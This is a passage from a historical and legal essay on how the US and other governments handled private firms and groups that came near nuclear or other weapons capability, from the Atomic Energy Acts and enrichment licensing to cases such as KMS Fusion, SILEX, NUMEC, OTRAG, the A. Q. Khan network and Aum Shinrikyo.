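Owners did receive compensation. Those whose patents Congress revoked could claim it from the AEC, which had to set up a Patent Compensation Board. The AEC had to consider how novel, useful and important the invention was, how much the government had used it, and whether federal money had paid for it. An inventor without a patent could ask for an award, but the AEC could refuse. When the AEC took property, an owner who thought the price was too low received half of it immediately and could sue for the rest. If the AEC valued a stock of uranium at $100,000 and a court later valued it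 at $150,000, the owner would get $50,000 immediately and $100,000 after the judgment.

These clauses applied to fairly few people, because the government already owned most of what it was monopolising. The AEC took over its plants, material and bombs from the army. Congress closed the field to future competitors and cancelled some patents, but it didn't have to seize a working bomb factory or face a company with its own arsenal. The Act is therefore weak evidence about how a state would treat an independent firm that already had such a capability. It is better evidence for Ben Thompson's point about timing, because Congress acted while private owners were still hypothetical and met little resistance as a result.

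### The contractors stay on

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could have replaced the companies with civil servants. In a report to Congress covering 1950, it said it had kept them because the plants were running well in 1947 and a change of management might have slowed or stopped production. It called these "risks too grave to be accepted". When the AEC later considered running new projects itself, it concluded each time that an experienced company would be faster.

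This arrangement became known as the government-owned, contractor-operated model. General Electric ran Hanford, and its contract also covered the nearby town of Richland, including housing and buses for its 22,000 inhabitants. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs. The AEC compared its major contractors to branch offices. It set their objectives, the president decided each year how much material they would produce, and federal auditors examined their books. The AEC advanced money into a special bank account, paid the running costs and bore the special risks. Some companies also received a fee, but universities generally did not.

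A typical production contract made all work subject to the approval of an AEC official, who could direct everything or leave the company largely alone. The firms therefore had considerable practical influence. They knew how the plants worked, and the AEC admitted that the system gave them information their competitors could not get, which is why it tried to bring in more companies. It also said contracting laid "the groundwork for eventual termination of Government monopoly", since firms that had learned the technology inside the programme could one day use it in business. Buck notes that the US government had previously used such a system only in national emergencies.

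### How industry got reactors, fuel and enrichment

Only four years later, Congress began to end the monopoly on civilian technology. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, so American secrecy protected less, and the government had enough uranium for its military needs. President Eisenhower told the United Nations in December 1953 that peaceful atomic power was already possible. In February 1954 he asked Congress for a law that would let both private and public developers take part and let the government share information with other nations.

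The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors under licence and gave them more access to technical data. They still could not own the fuel, which Congress had renamed "special nuclear material", so an electricity company that bought a reactor had to lease the enriched uranium from the government. The Act kept separate chapters on the control of information and on patents, but it narrowed the ban on patents. Inventors could once again patent ways of producing fissile material, though not inventions useful only in an atomic weapon.

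In August 1964 President Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which let licensed companies own the fuel as well. From 1969 they could bring their own uranium to the government's plants and pay to have it enriched. After June 1973 owners of power reactors had to own their enriched uranium fuel, which no private company could legally have owned 27 years earlier.

Enrichment remained a state business for longer, partly because the same machines can make reactor fuel and bomb material. In 1990 Congress required enrichment plants to obtain a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation when Congress split up the AEC in the mid-1970s. An applicant must go through a public hearing and an environmental review, buy liability insurance and pass an inspection before starting up. The government privatised its own enrichment business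 in 1998. The NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing* lists three large commercial plants that the agency licensed between 2006 and 2011. By 2020 only one was in full operation, the Urenco plant at Eunice, New Mexico, which opened in 2010.

These companies are private only in a qualified sense. Urenco's shareholders include the British and Dutch governments. Another licence holder, American Centrifuge Operating, leases its building in Ohio from the Department of Energy and signed a contract with the department in 2022 to produce a more highly enriched reactor fuel. In January 2026 the department gave a $900 million contract for such fuel to General Matter, which leases the old government site at Paducah. The state no longer has to own the plants, but it is still their landlord, customer or regulator, and sometimes all three.

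Companies can possess even weapons-usable material. BWX Technologies and its subsidiary Nuclear Fuel Services hold NRC licences to handle highly enriched uranium, which they make into fuel for the navy's reactors. In 1946 Congress tried to keep private holders from ever accumulating enough material for a bomb. Congress now relies on guards, inspections, material accounting and the threat of prison to keep licensed companies from misusing it.

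### What the law still forbids

The ban on private weapons is now section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. § 2122). No person, inside or outside the United States, may knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon, or make, transfer, acquire, receive, possess, import, export or use one. Possessing one and threatening to use it is also a crime. The only exception is for the government's own weapons programme. The Act's rule for reactors forbids a similar list of acts but allows them with a licence. Section 92 has no licensing provision, so a company cannot qualify to own an atomic weapon, however careful, secure or loyal it is.

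The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose main purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The definition excludes a missile that can be separated from its warhead, so an aerospace company can build missiles for nuclear warheads without making an atomic weapon.

Until December 2004, the ban dealt mainly with making, holding and trading weapons, although other laws already covered secrets and materials. Congress then made it much broader by adding development, receipt, use and threats, and by extending it to conduct abroad in certain cases, for example when the offender or the victim is American.

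Congress also raised the penalty that year. In 1946, the maximum for an unauthorised bomb-maker without hostile intent had been five years in prison. Under *42 USC 2272*, section 222 of the Act, anyone who breaks the weapons ban, or attempts or conspires to, faces at least 25 years and possibly life, with a fine of up to $2 million. The minimum rises to 30 years if the offender uses the weapon, or possesses it and threatens to use it, and life imprisonment is mandatory if the crime kills someone. Running an unlicensed reactor carries up to ten years, or up to life if the person meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

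A private contractor's employees still assemble and dismantle finished nuclear warheads at the Pantex plant in Texas. Leopold Aschenbrenner's remark that companies help make parts but may never possess a finished weapon is therefore slightly inaccurate. However, the government owns the warheads and the building, and the contractor has no right to decide where the weapons go next.

### A duty on every state

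American law could not stop a private group from building a bomb in a country that had no law against it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the main agreement on the spread of nuclear weapons, forbids the recognised nuclear powers to transfer weapons to any recipient, including companies and terrorists. But it does not expressly require governments to outlaw private bomb-making within their borders.

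In April 2004, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind all members. Under the resolution, states must not give any support to non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. States must also adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use these weapons or delivery systems, "in particular for terrorist purposes". They must account for related materials, protect them physically and control their export.

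A committee of the Council collects reports on what each state has done, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. The resolution requires every state to have "appropriate effective" laws, but governments decide what those are, and enforcement depends on each country's police, customs officers and courts.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" when carrying out the activities it covers. A contractor that assembles warheads for the US government is therefore outside the ban. If the same company built a warhead for itself, it would be a non-state actor, and every government would have a duty to forbid the work.

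## What did Washington do when private firms came near weapons technology?

No American company is known to have tried to build its own nuclear weapon, so no court has applied the weapons ban to one. But officials in Washington have dealt with firms that found new ways to compress fusion fuel or enrich uranium, a firm that lost track of bomb-grade uranium, and a magazine that wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb.

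Washington's most unusual power over these firms was its control of information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was the first US statute to set up a programme for restricting information, and Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, says that only the Act's 1954 successor has done so since. Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it is created, so a company could break the rules with an idea it had developed itself.

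### KMS Fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the sun and in hydrogen bombs. In laser fusion, a laser strikes a tiny shell filled with fuel. The shell's outer surface blows off, and the recoil squeezes the fuel until some of its nuclei fuse. A machine that did this many times a second might run a power station. Weapons designers also compress fusion fuel, and they had the idea first. By 1963 Livermore, a government weapons laboratory in California, was running secret experiments with a 12-beam laser, according to Mehlhorn's *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy* (2024).

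Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, came to the idea a few years later. The AEC had sent him to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union in 1968 and had then given him a grant to study fusion. He told the historian Alex Wellerstein (*Interview of Keith Brueckner*, 2008) that he had set out to calculate how a laser would heat a ball of fuel and was surprised to find that the ball imploded. Brueckner was also a consultant to KMS Industries, a Michigan company run by Keeve Siegel, a professor who had made money from patents and earlier businesses. Siegel put his fortune into a subsidiary, KMS Fusion, which hired about 40 scientists. They hoped to build a small reactor for a few million dollars.

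Brueckner himself took his results to the AEC's director of classification, who advised him to apply for patents. In 1969, however, AEC security officials told him that his work was classified and that he must stop. They had some grounds for suspicion, since Brueckner had consulted for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and a Los Alamos scientist accused him of stealing the idea. Brueckner denied it, but conceded to Wellerstein that his knowledge of the bomb might have influenced his early designs. The invention was only partly private, because it drew on an AEC grant and the work of a weapons consultant.

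Siegel and Brueckner appealed to the commissioners. The chairman, Glenn Seaborg, let them continue under secrecy rules, and Brueckner thought they had lost only a few months. He remembered the AEC as strict but reasonable, though Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a different impression. Wellerstein, who has used freedom of information requests to piece together this history (Scienceline, 2015), also found signs in Brueckner's papers that the project could hire only American citizens who had not worked on military lasers. Charles Armentrout, a physicist who joined KMS in the 1980s, gives a harsher account in *KMS Fusion* on his blog, LastTechAge. He says officials tried to confiscate the original notes and kept the company away from the government's own laser fusion results.

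The secrecy rules harmed KMS beyond the initial delay. Brueckner filed one patent application in July 1970 and received the patent in October 1981. In 1972 the AEC declassified some of the basic principles, and John Nuckolls of Livermore published them in *Nature*. Brueckner had no warning and was upset to read points he had not been free to make himself. The AEC regulated KMS and also owned its main competitors, so it could decide who published first.

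On 1 May 1974, KMS nevertheless produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, a sign that some nuclei had fused. Time reported that the company called this a "definitive step" towards taming fusion. Livermore scientists came to check the data. According to a story that older colleagues told Armentrout, KMS declared its mirror system a corporate secret, moved it to a closet for the visit and posted guards at the door.

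By then private money was running out, and Siegel turned to the government. In February 1975 the company received a federal contract worth $350,000. The New York Sun's *The Hottest Story Ever Told?* recounts that Siegel collapsed a month later while testifying to Congress and died the next day. By February 1978 KMS had received about $22 million, according to *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc., in the Department of Energy's Laser Fusion Program* (Staats, 1978). Elmer Staats, the comptroller general, judged the company's work satisfactory except for its laser, which could reach only about a quarter of the promised power. The Department of Energy assigned its own laboratories to prove that laser fusion could work, and KMS supported them, chiefly by making the fuel pellets. KMS later lost that contract to competitors and closed, in 1990 according to Armentrout and in 1993 according to Mehlhorn.

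Armentrout blames KMS's decline partly on hostility from the laboratories and partly on the company's own foolish politics. But KMS would probably have failed anyway because of the physics. Its scientists thought a kilojoule of laser energy might ignite a pellet, and Brueckner later said they were off by a factor of a thousand. Livermore did not achieve ignition until 2022, with a laser far more expensive than a small company in Michigan could afford. The government slowed KMS at first, then kept it in business on government terms for more than a decade.

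### Private centrifuge research

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall. The Manhattan Project had abandoned the method because the machines kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist held in the Soviet Union after the war, helped develop a small, simple centrifuge there, and between 1958 and 1960 he reproduced it at the University of Virginia. *The American Gas Centrifuge Past, Present, and Future* (Waters, 2003) reports that it ran on less than ten watts. Private companies saw a chance to compete with the government's enormous diffusion plants. A General Electric study concluded that a centrifuge plant could match the Atomic Energy Commission's prices within about five years.

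The AEC knew the companies were interested because they brought it their studies and requests. Burr (2015) recounts in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* that the AEC's chairman, John McCone, told the secretary of state in 1960 that General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop the gas centrifuge without secrecy. The two firms disliked what McCone called the "dead hand of bureaucracy".

The features that attracted companies also made the centrifuge dangerous. Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, reported in February 1960 that a small secret plant able to supply a few bombs would not be too hard to build. It would need about four megawatts of electricity, while a diffusion plant needed hundreds. The AEC's research director thought 20 countries could build a plant producing enough uranium for about ten weapons a year. Officials worried mainly about foreign governments, but McCone joked to a congressional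 committee that the technology might be within reach of "a group of Chicago gangsters".

The AEC responded in 1960 by classifying new centrifuge designs, the linking of machines into chains, and complete plants. It left earlier publications unclassified because it could not recall them. The AEC had already declassified much of its centrifuge research, but its policy let it withhold anything that could reasonably help to produce uranium-235 in large quantities, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). As the machines improved, more of the work fell under that policy.

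Secrecy at home would have achieved little if German and Dutch researchers had kept publishing. American diplomats persuaded both governments to classify new work too, as Britain already did. A State Department official warned that German companies might demand compensation for their investments, and another feared that they would tell both governments to go to hell. McCone himself doubted that secrecy could last long but thought it "worth trying".

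Private engineers still built centrifuges, but the AEC paid for the work and set the terms. It hired Union Carbide in 1960 and the Garrett Corporation in 1961, and within ten years they had machines about a hundred times as productive as Zippe's. For a time, some companies also worked at their own expense under the AEC's secrecy rules. The AEC then prohibited private work on enrichment, apparently in 1967. Around January of that year, an AEC task force had concluded that the AEC's latest centrifuges could help more countries become nuclear powers, and sooner, and had recommended keeping the controls. Only 500 to 600 Americans had ever been cleared for centrifuge secrets, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion, and every new private laboratory would have added to the number cleared for centrifuges.

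The companies lost a possible line of business but kept their others, and there is no sign that the AEC paid them for the work they gave up. In June 1971 the AEC reversed its decision because the country needed more enrichment plants and the administration wanted private industry to build them. Seven companies, including General Electric, Exxon Nuclear and Westinghouse, received access to the secret technology and permission to do their own research.

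The seven firms did not rush to invest. In *Supplying enriched uranium*, Abajian and Fishman complained in 1973 that nobody had yet offered to build a plant, partly because the AEC still kept detailed cost figures secret. They had an interest in the matter, since Abajian was chairman of Electro-Nucleonics, one of the seven. The government later started its own centrifuge plant in Ohio but abandoned it in 1985. Meanwhile, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had pooled their research and founded the enrichment company Urenco. Despite the secrecy, a Pakistani metallurgist stole designs from a Dutch plant in the 1970s.

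### SILEX

In the 1990s Silex Systems, a small Australian company, developed SILEX, a way to enrich uranium with lasers. The laser excites molecules containing one uranium isotope more than molecules containing the other, which makes the two easier to separate. If the process worked on an industrial scale, it would probably be cheaper than centrifuges. A SILEX plant might also fit into a smaller building, which would make an illegal one harder to find.

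Silex Systems, the Australian company that developed the SILEX process for enriching uranium, never hid the process from Washington. In 1996 the company licensed the technology to USEC, which the US government was about to privatise, and USEC paid for further development. The US and Australian governments then negotiated an agreement on how to share and protect the technology, so American officials had known about SILEX for years before they classified it.

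In June 2001, the Department of Energy ruled that the SILEX process contained Restricted Data, even though a private company had generated it. Public interest groups had objected to classifying private inventions at all, so in 1998 the department had adopted a rule that only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary could make such a decision. Secrecy News (2001) reported that the department used what an official called a "non-adversarial" process for SILEX, and that the owners did not contest the result.

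Silex Systems could no longer publish the details of its technology, choose its partners freely or hire people without security clearance for the secret work. But it still owned the technology, and classification may have helped it a little by keeping competitors from learning how the process worked. The company also had good commercial reasons to cooperate because it wanted to sell enrichment in the United States.

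USEC withdrew in 2003, and General Electric licensed the process three years later. Arms control advocates, including the Federation of American Scientists, argued that the risk of it spreading to other countries weighed against using it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission nonetheless licensed a full-scale plant in North Carolina in 2012. The companies never built it, for commercial reasons. Silex and Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, took over the American venture in 2021 and have since planned a plant at Paducah, Kentucky.

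SILEX was not the only private information the United States had classified under the Atomic Energy Act, although people outside government thought for a time that it was. The Federation of American Scientists later published a correction. One senior classification official knew of another case, also a laser enrichment method, and his predecessor recalled that the government had classified some of the KMS work under the Act. There may be others, since a company that quietly accepts classification has little reason to tell anyone and may not be free to.

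### NUMEC

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) held highly enriched uranium but had no secret invention. The chemist Zalman Shapiro founded the firm in 1957 in Apollo, a small town near Pittsburgh. It turned the uranium into fuel for naval reactors and an experimental rocket engine. Most of the uranium belonged to the government, which required NUMEC to pay for any losses.

In 1965 AEC inspectors checked NUMEC's inventory and estimated that the company had lost about 178 kilograms of uranium-235 since it opened. They could attribute about 84 kilograms to the uranium that any such plant loses in its pipes, filters, floors and waste. They could not explain the other 94 kilograms, which would have been enough for several bombs. A later official count put the loss before 1968 at 269 kilograms.

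The AEC treated the problem mainly as a debt. It questioned employees, found no evidence of theft and billed the company, which paid roughly a million dollars. It did not seize the plant or withdraw its licence. The AEC had reason to prefer an innocent explanation, because it had supplied the uranium and written the accounting rules. Its powers over licensees were also limited. *AEC Omnibus Legislation-1969* (U.S. Congress, 1969), a hearing record, shows that in January 1969 the AEC asked Congress for authority to fine those who broke its rules and for heavier criminal penalties for diverting nuclear material. The record also includes a 1967 advisory panel report on safeguarding such material.

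Shapiro had business dealings in Israel, which was secretly developing nuclear weapons, and senior CIA officials came to believe that uranium from Apollo had gone there. The FBI investigated Shapiro in the late 1960s and reopened the matter in 1976. Shapiro always denied the allegation, and prosecutors never charged anyone. Workers who later dismantled the plant found some uranium in the building, but neither that discovery nor the intelligence has established how much of the loss was waste.

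NUMEC's owners sold the company in 1967 to Atlantic Richfield, an oil company, which sold it in 1971 to Babcock & Wilcox, a maker of reactors and boilers. The plant continued to process uranium until 1983. Although NUMEC had lost enough material for several weapons, officials let private firms keep handling such material under stricter rules.

The NUMEC case is evidence against the assumption that a state will always react forcefully when a company comes near a bomb. NUMEC held the scarcest ingredient, and some officials suspected that it had armed a foreign country. But officials had no proof, and they needed companies that could make reactor fuel. They also had little reason to think that Shapiro wanted a bomb for himself or meant to defy the government. The suspected crime was theft for another state, which is a different threat from the private rival in Ben Thompson's forecast.

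### *The Progressive*

In early 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance. Morland claimed to have worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb by reading public sources, interviewing scientists and touring weapons plants with official permission. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons and did little to stop other countries from building them.

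A draft reached a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who passed it to the Department of Energy. The magazine also sent the department material to check for accuracy. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it, but the editors refused.

The department had to ask the Justice Department to seek a court order because it had no power to ban the article itself. The request relied on a section of the Atomic Energy Act that allows injunctions against people who are about to break the law. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that he was restricting the press in a way American courts had rarely allowed, but he reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would only delay an article, while wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to nuclear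 war.

The magazine received no compensation. It lost about six months and spent heavily on lawyers. The secrecy rules kept its editors from seeing some of the court papers. During the appeal, its supporters found documents on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library that contained some of the same information, which weakened the claim that it was still secret.

In September another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, set out similar ideas. The government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue, and prosecutors charged nobody. Because the case ended early, the appeals court never ruled on whether the government may suppress private ideas in this way. Four physicists, DeVolpi, Marsh and two colleagues, wrote a book about the dispute, *Born Secret* (1981).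 A U.S. House of Representatives committee report, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), considered Restricted Data alongside secret patents and private research on codes.

### Control without ownership

| Case | What the private party had | What officials used | Cost to the private party | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMS Fusion, from 1969 | A laser fusion method | Secrecy, permission, then contracts | Months of delay; a patent held up for 11 years | Worked for the government; closed in the early 1990s |
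| Centrifuge research, 1960s | Plans for cheaper enrichment | Secrecy, then a ban on private work | A possible business | AEC lifted the ban in 1971 |
| SILEX, 2001 | A laser enrichment method | Secrecy, with the owners' consent | Freedom to publish and share | Owners kept the technology |
| NUMEC, 1965 | Bomb-grade uranium | Audits, a bill and FBI inquiries | About $1 million | Changed owners; no charges |
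| *The Progressive*, 1979 | An article on the hydrogen bomb | A court injunction | Six months and legal fees | Published the article |

The government did not take over any of these companies or order one to close. It came closest in the 1960s, when the Atomic Energy Commission stopped a whole line of private research, but the firms stayed in business and could later apply to resume it. In the other cases, officials kept information secret, gave or withheld permission, signed contracts and went to court.

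These methods worked best on companies that needed something from the government. KMS needed clearance at first and money later, Silex Systems wanted access to the American market, and NUMEC depended on government uranium. *The Progressive* needed nothing from the government, so officials had to persuade a judge, and they lost control of the information anyway when another publication printed it. Secrecy in laser fusion was also becoming less effective by the 1990s. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports that when the Department of Energy declassified parts of Livermore's programme, it acknowledged that foreign researchers were already publishing similar results.

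Thompson could claim some support from this record, because he predicts submission as one possible outcome and the companies all eventually accepted the government's terms. But those terms were fairly mild. KMS had to keep secrets and Silex had to choose its partners carefully, yet both remained private companies with their own shareholders. If this is what Thompson means by submission, he is predicting something close to ordinary regulation of a dangerous industry. Nothing in the record supports the stronger version of his forecast, in which the state seizes or destroys the firm.

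It does not refute that version either, because no private firm is known to have held a working bomb. KMS had produced a few neutrons, the centrifuge companies had plans and prototypes, and Morland had an explanation. NUMEC handled enough uranium for several weapons, but there is no evidence that it tried to make one. Each would have needed years of further work, and probably a large, visible plant, before it could threaten anybody. Washington had time to be patient, and it might have behaved very differently towards a company that already had the weapon and refused to give it up.

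## How did governments treat private weapons ventures outside the United States?

The American firms worked under one country's laws, so officials could usually restrain them by refusing a clearance or a contract. Ventures that crossed borders were harder to restrain. Governments had to persuade other governments to help stop a West German rocket company, a Canadian gun designer and the suppliers of a nuclear smuggling ring. A Japanese sect made nerve agent on its own land in Japan, where the police had the power to stop it but acted too late.

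### OTRAG

Lutz Kayser, a West German engineer, founded OTRAG in 1974. He hoped to launch satellites for about a tenth of the usual price by mass-producing simple rocket units and bundling them together. About 600 private investors backed him, and Kurt Debus, a former director of NASA's Kennedy Space Center, chaired the board. The company needed empty land for its tests and leased a huge tract in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A rocket that can reach orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. Debus worried that Zaire would acquire missile technology from the site, but Kayser went ahead.

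OTRAG's first two test rockets, in May 1977 and May 1978, rose about 15 and 30 kilometres. The third crashed within seconds while Zaire's president, Mobutu Sese Seko, watched. None came close to orbit, but the company had already alarmed several governments. The journalist Tad Szulc wrote that OTRAG was a front for West German tests of cruise missiles, in breach of a 1954 treaty that limited the country's rearmament. The magazine Reason's *African Deception* (1978) disputed his story. US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked the CIA what the company was doing. The agency replied within three days, according to its covering note, *West German Rocket Firm OTRAG* (1978), and enclosed an "alleged copy" of OTRAG's contract, which a Paris magazine had printed nine months earlier.

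Zaire ended the contract by April 1979. Accounts differ on who persuaded Mobutu. Some name France and the Soviet Union, which opposed German long-range rockets, and another names the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. The journal article *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* (2025) lists West Germany among the company's opponents, alongside the United States and the Soviet Union. If Schmidt did help to evict OTRAG, Szulc's theory is hard to believe, because the chancellor would have been sabotaging his own secret programme.

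OTRAG then moved to the Libyan desert, which made the problem worse. The Christian Science Monitor's *German rocketmaker halts operations in Libya* cited American and European intelligence reports that Libyan officers ran much of the operation. The company denied using its peaceful programme to hide military sales. It suspended work there in late 1981 under pressure from the West German government, though some engineers stayed, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons*. Launch records list seven more flights from the site in 1982.

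OTRAG moved out of Zaire about two years after its first launch, and its work in Libya was suspended nearly three years after that. The company closed in 1987. Its Libyan host is the only government known to have taken its equipment, when Muammar Gaddafi confiscated what the company left behind. Also in 1987, the G7 governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, replacing the improvised diplomacy they had used on OTRAG with common export rules.

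### Gerald Bull

Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer, developed long-range artillery for the Canadian and American armed forces in the 1960s. He also wanted to fire satellites into orbit from a giant gun. When the two governments cut his funding, he founded the Space Research Corporation on a site that straddled the Quebec-Vermont border and looked for other customers.

In the late 1970s the company sold South Africa howitzer technology and more than 50,000 shells despite a UN arms embargo, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Bizarre Story of Saddam Hussein’s Failed “Supergun”*. The sales broke American export law, and Bull spent six months in prison in 1980. A congressional report later concluded that he had met the South Africans through a CIA official, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Found to Have Eased Way for Iraqi Supergun*.

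Iraq first approached Bull in 1981, and in 1988 it paid him $25 million to begin work on a series of enormous guns. Western governments did little to stop him at first. Two British engineering firms that made steel tubes for the project were in touch with the British government about the order in 1988. In 1989 Bull's company in Maryland applied to sell Iraq two computers, supposedly for a state car factory. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that an American interagency group recommended approval despite Bull's conviction and concerns that he was working for the Iraqi military.

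On 22 March 1990, someone shot Bull dead outside his flat in Brussels. Two weeks later, British customs officers seized eight huge steel tubes that were labelled as oil pipes and awaiting shipment to Iraq. Other governments found parts elsewhere in Europe. A British prosecution collapsed. UN inspectors destroyed the components in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

Bull's conviction, his Iraqi contract and the seizures are all documented, but no court has identified his killer. His family blames Israel, which was particularly alarmed by the gun and denies any part in the murder. If the family is right, an enemy of his customer took the harshest action against any weapons entrepreneur in this group. Bull's own government and its allies had used export licences and courts inconsistently.

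### The suppliers of A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Frits Veerman, a Dutch colleague, warned about Khan's behaviour and later lost his own job. Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted* reports that Khan's employer, a Urenco subcontractor, moved him to another post in 1975 after suspicions arose. Khan soon left for Pakistan, where he ran the enrichment programme and bought parts through European engineers and traders.

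Khan later used this purchasing network to sell nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the network a hybrid because it combined the products of a state programme with private suppliers. How much Pakistan's government knew is disputed. Khan confessed in 2004 but afterwards claimed he had followed orders. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, find that claim barely credible and say he acted without authority in supplying Libya and Iran.

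Libya wanted a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which required about a million parts. Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, placed part of the order with SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering firm with about 30 permanent staff. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) reported that the staff thought they were making components for the oil and gas industry. Tahir had sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, who took back the drawings after each job and said he was protecting trade secrets.

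The police inquiry was awkward because the prime minister's son controlled SCOPE's parent group. The police concluded that the management had not known what the parts were for. Local nuclear experts who saw photographs of the parts could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge, which supports that finding. The US government still sanctioned the parent group's chief executive in 2009, and he contested the decision.

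Western intelligence agencies had informants inside the network by 2003. On 4 October that year, with the shipowner's cooperation, American and Italian officials had five containers of SCOPE's parts removed from a German ship, the *BBC China*, at Taranto. The seizure gave American and British negotiators proof they could show to Gaddafi without exposing their informants, and he renounced his weapons programmes in December. Another container of centrifuge equipment still reached Libya in March 2004, as UN inspectors later found and the Mail & Guardian reported.

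Governments closed the network within months of the seizure, but they punished few of its members severely.

| Person | Part in the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Led it | Pardon, then house arrest until 2009 |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Khan's chief middleman | About four years' detention in Malaysia, without charge |
| Urs and Marco Tinner | Made and supplied parts | 50 and 41 months, already served |
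| Friedrich Tinner, their father | Supplied Khan from the 1970s | Two years, suspended |
| Gotthard Lerch | Supplied vacuum technology | Five and a half years; served about two |
| Gerhard Wisser | Ran the South African workshop | 18-year sentence, in practice mostly house arrest |
| Daniel Geiges | Worked for Wisser | 13 years, suspended |
| Peter Griffin | Accused of supplying machine tools | No prosecution; denies knowing their purpose |

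Weak laws and government secrecy made prosecution difficult. Time (2011) reported that Malaysia had no controls on the parts SCOPE made and that British customs had approved Griffin's exports. A German court abandoned Lerch's first trial in 2006 because the government had withheld documents, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*. At his second trial, Malaysia would not let Tahir travel to testify, and the CIA and British intelligence were reluctant to share what they knew. Prosecutors settled for a plea bargain in 2008.

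The United States tried to prevent a trial in Switzerland. The Tinners had agreed in June 2003 to work for the CIA, under a million-dollar contract with a front company. American officials pressed the Swiss government to treat them leniently, and the cabinet secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence, about 900,000 files. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from copies that officials had overlooked. In September 2012 the family pleaded guilty to helping Libya's weapons programme, and the sons had no more time to serve, as UPI (2012) reported. The judges accepted the plea bargain reluctantly. They thought the Tinners had helped the CIA mainly out of fear and for money, at a time when Tahir was slow to pay them.

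The United States also used sanctions, which required no trial. The State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) announced sanctions on 13 people and three private companies, including several people whom no court had convicted. The sanctions came more than five years after the seizure at Taranto and more than 30 years after Khan's Dutch employer first grew suspicious.

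### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect led by Shoko Asahara, came closest to being a private rival of the state. Asahara predicted an apocalyptic war, organised his followers into ministries and hoped to replace the government. He recruited science graduates, and by late 1993 they had made the nerve agent sarin. The sect meant to use the weapon itself, so it had no foreign customer.

Aum's nuclear plans made much less progress. The sect bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where members looked for uranium, and a senior member's notes from his dealings in Russia included a question about the price of a warhead. There is no good evidence that Aum ever obtained a nuclear weapon or the material for one. In 1993, Australian customs officers found undeclared chemicals in the luggage of one group of members. A court fined two members, who had already left the country.

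Japanese officials had several warnings. In November 1989 Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented families opposed to the sect, along with his wife and baby son. The killers left a sect badge in the house, but the police treated the case as a disappearance for years. The sect had won legal status as a religious corporation that summer, which made officials wary of interfering. In June 1994 the sect released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people, one of whom died years later. The police first suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims.

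That July, neighbours of Aum's compound near Mount Fuji complained of fumes. Police scientists found sarin residue in the soil there in November, and a newspaper published the finding on 1 January 1995. The police planned a raid for late March. Asahara expected it, and on 20 March his followers released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Police stormed the compound two days later.

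The state then responded forcefully. Producing sarin was not a crime in itself until parliament passed a law in April 1995. Police arrested hundreds of Asahara's followers and, in May, Asahara himself. A court dissolved the religious corporation in October, and Japan hanged Asahara and 12 others in 2018. But an official commission declined to ban the group outright in 1997, and the group's successors still operate legally under surveillance.

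Ben Thompson's forecast assumes that a state will recognise a private rival while the state can still stop it. Japan could easily have defeated Aum at any time, but the police took more than five years after the Sakamoto murders to move against it. They saw a religious group with angry neighbours, and few people expected such a group to have a chemical weapons factory.

### Gentle and harsh treatment

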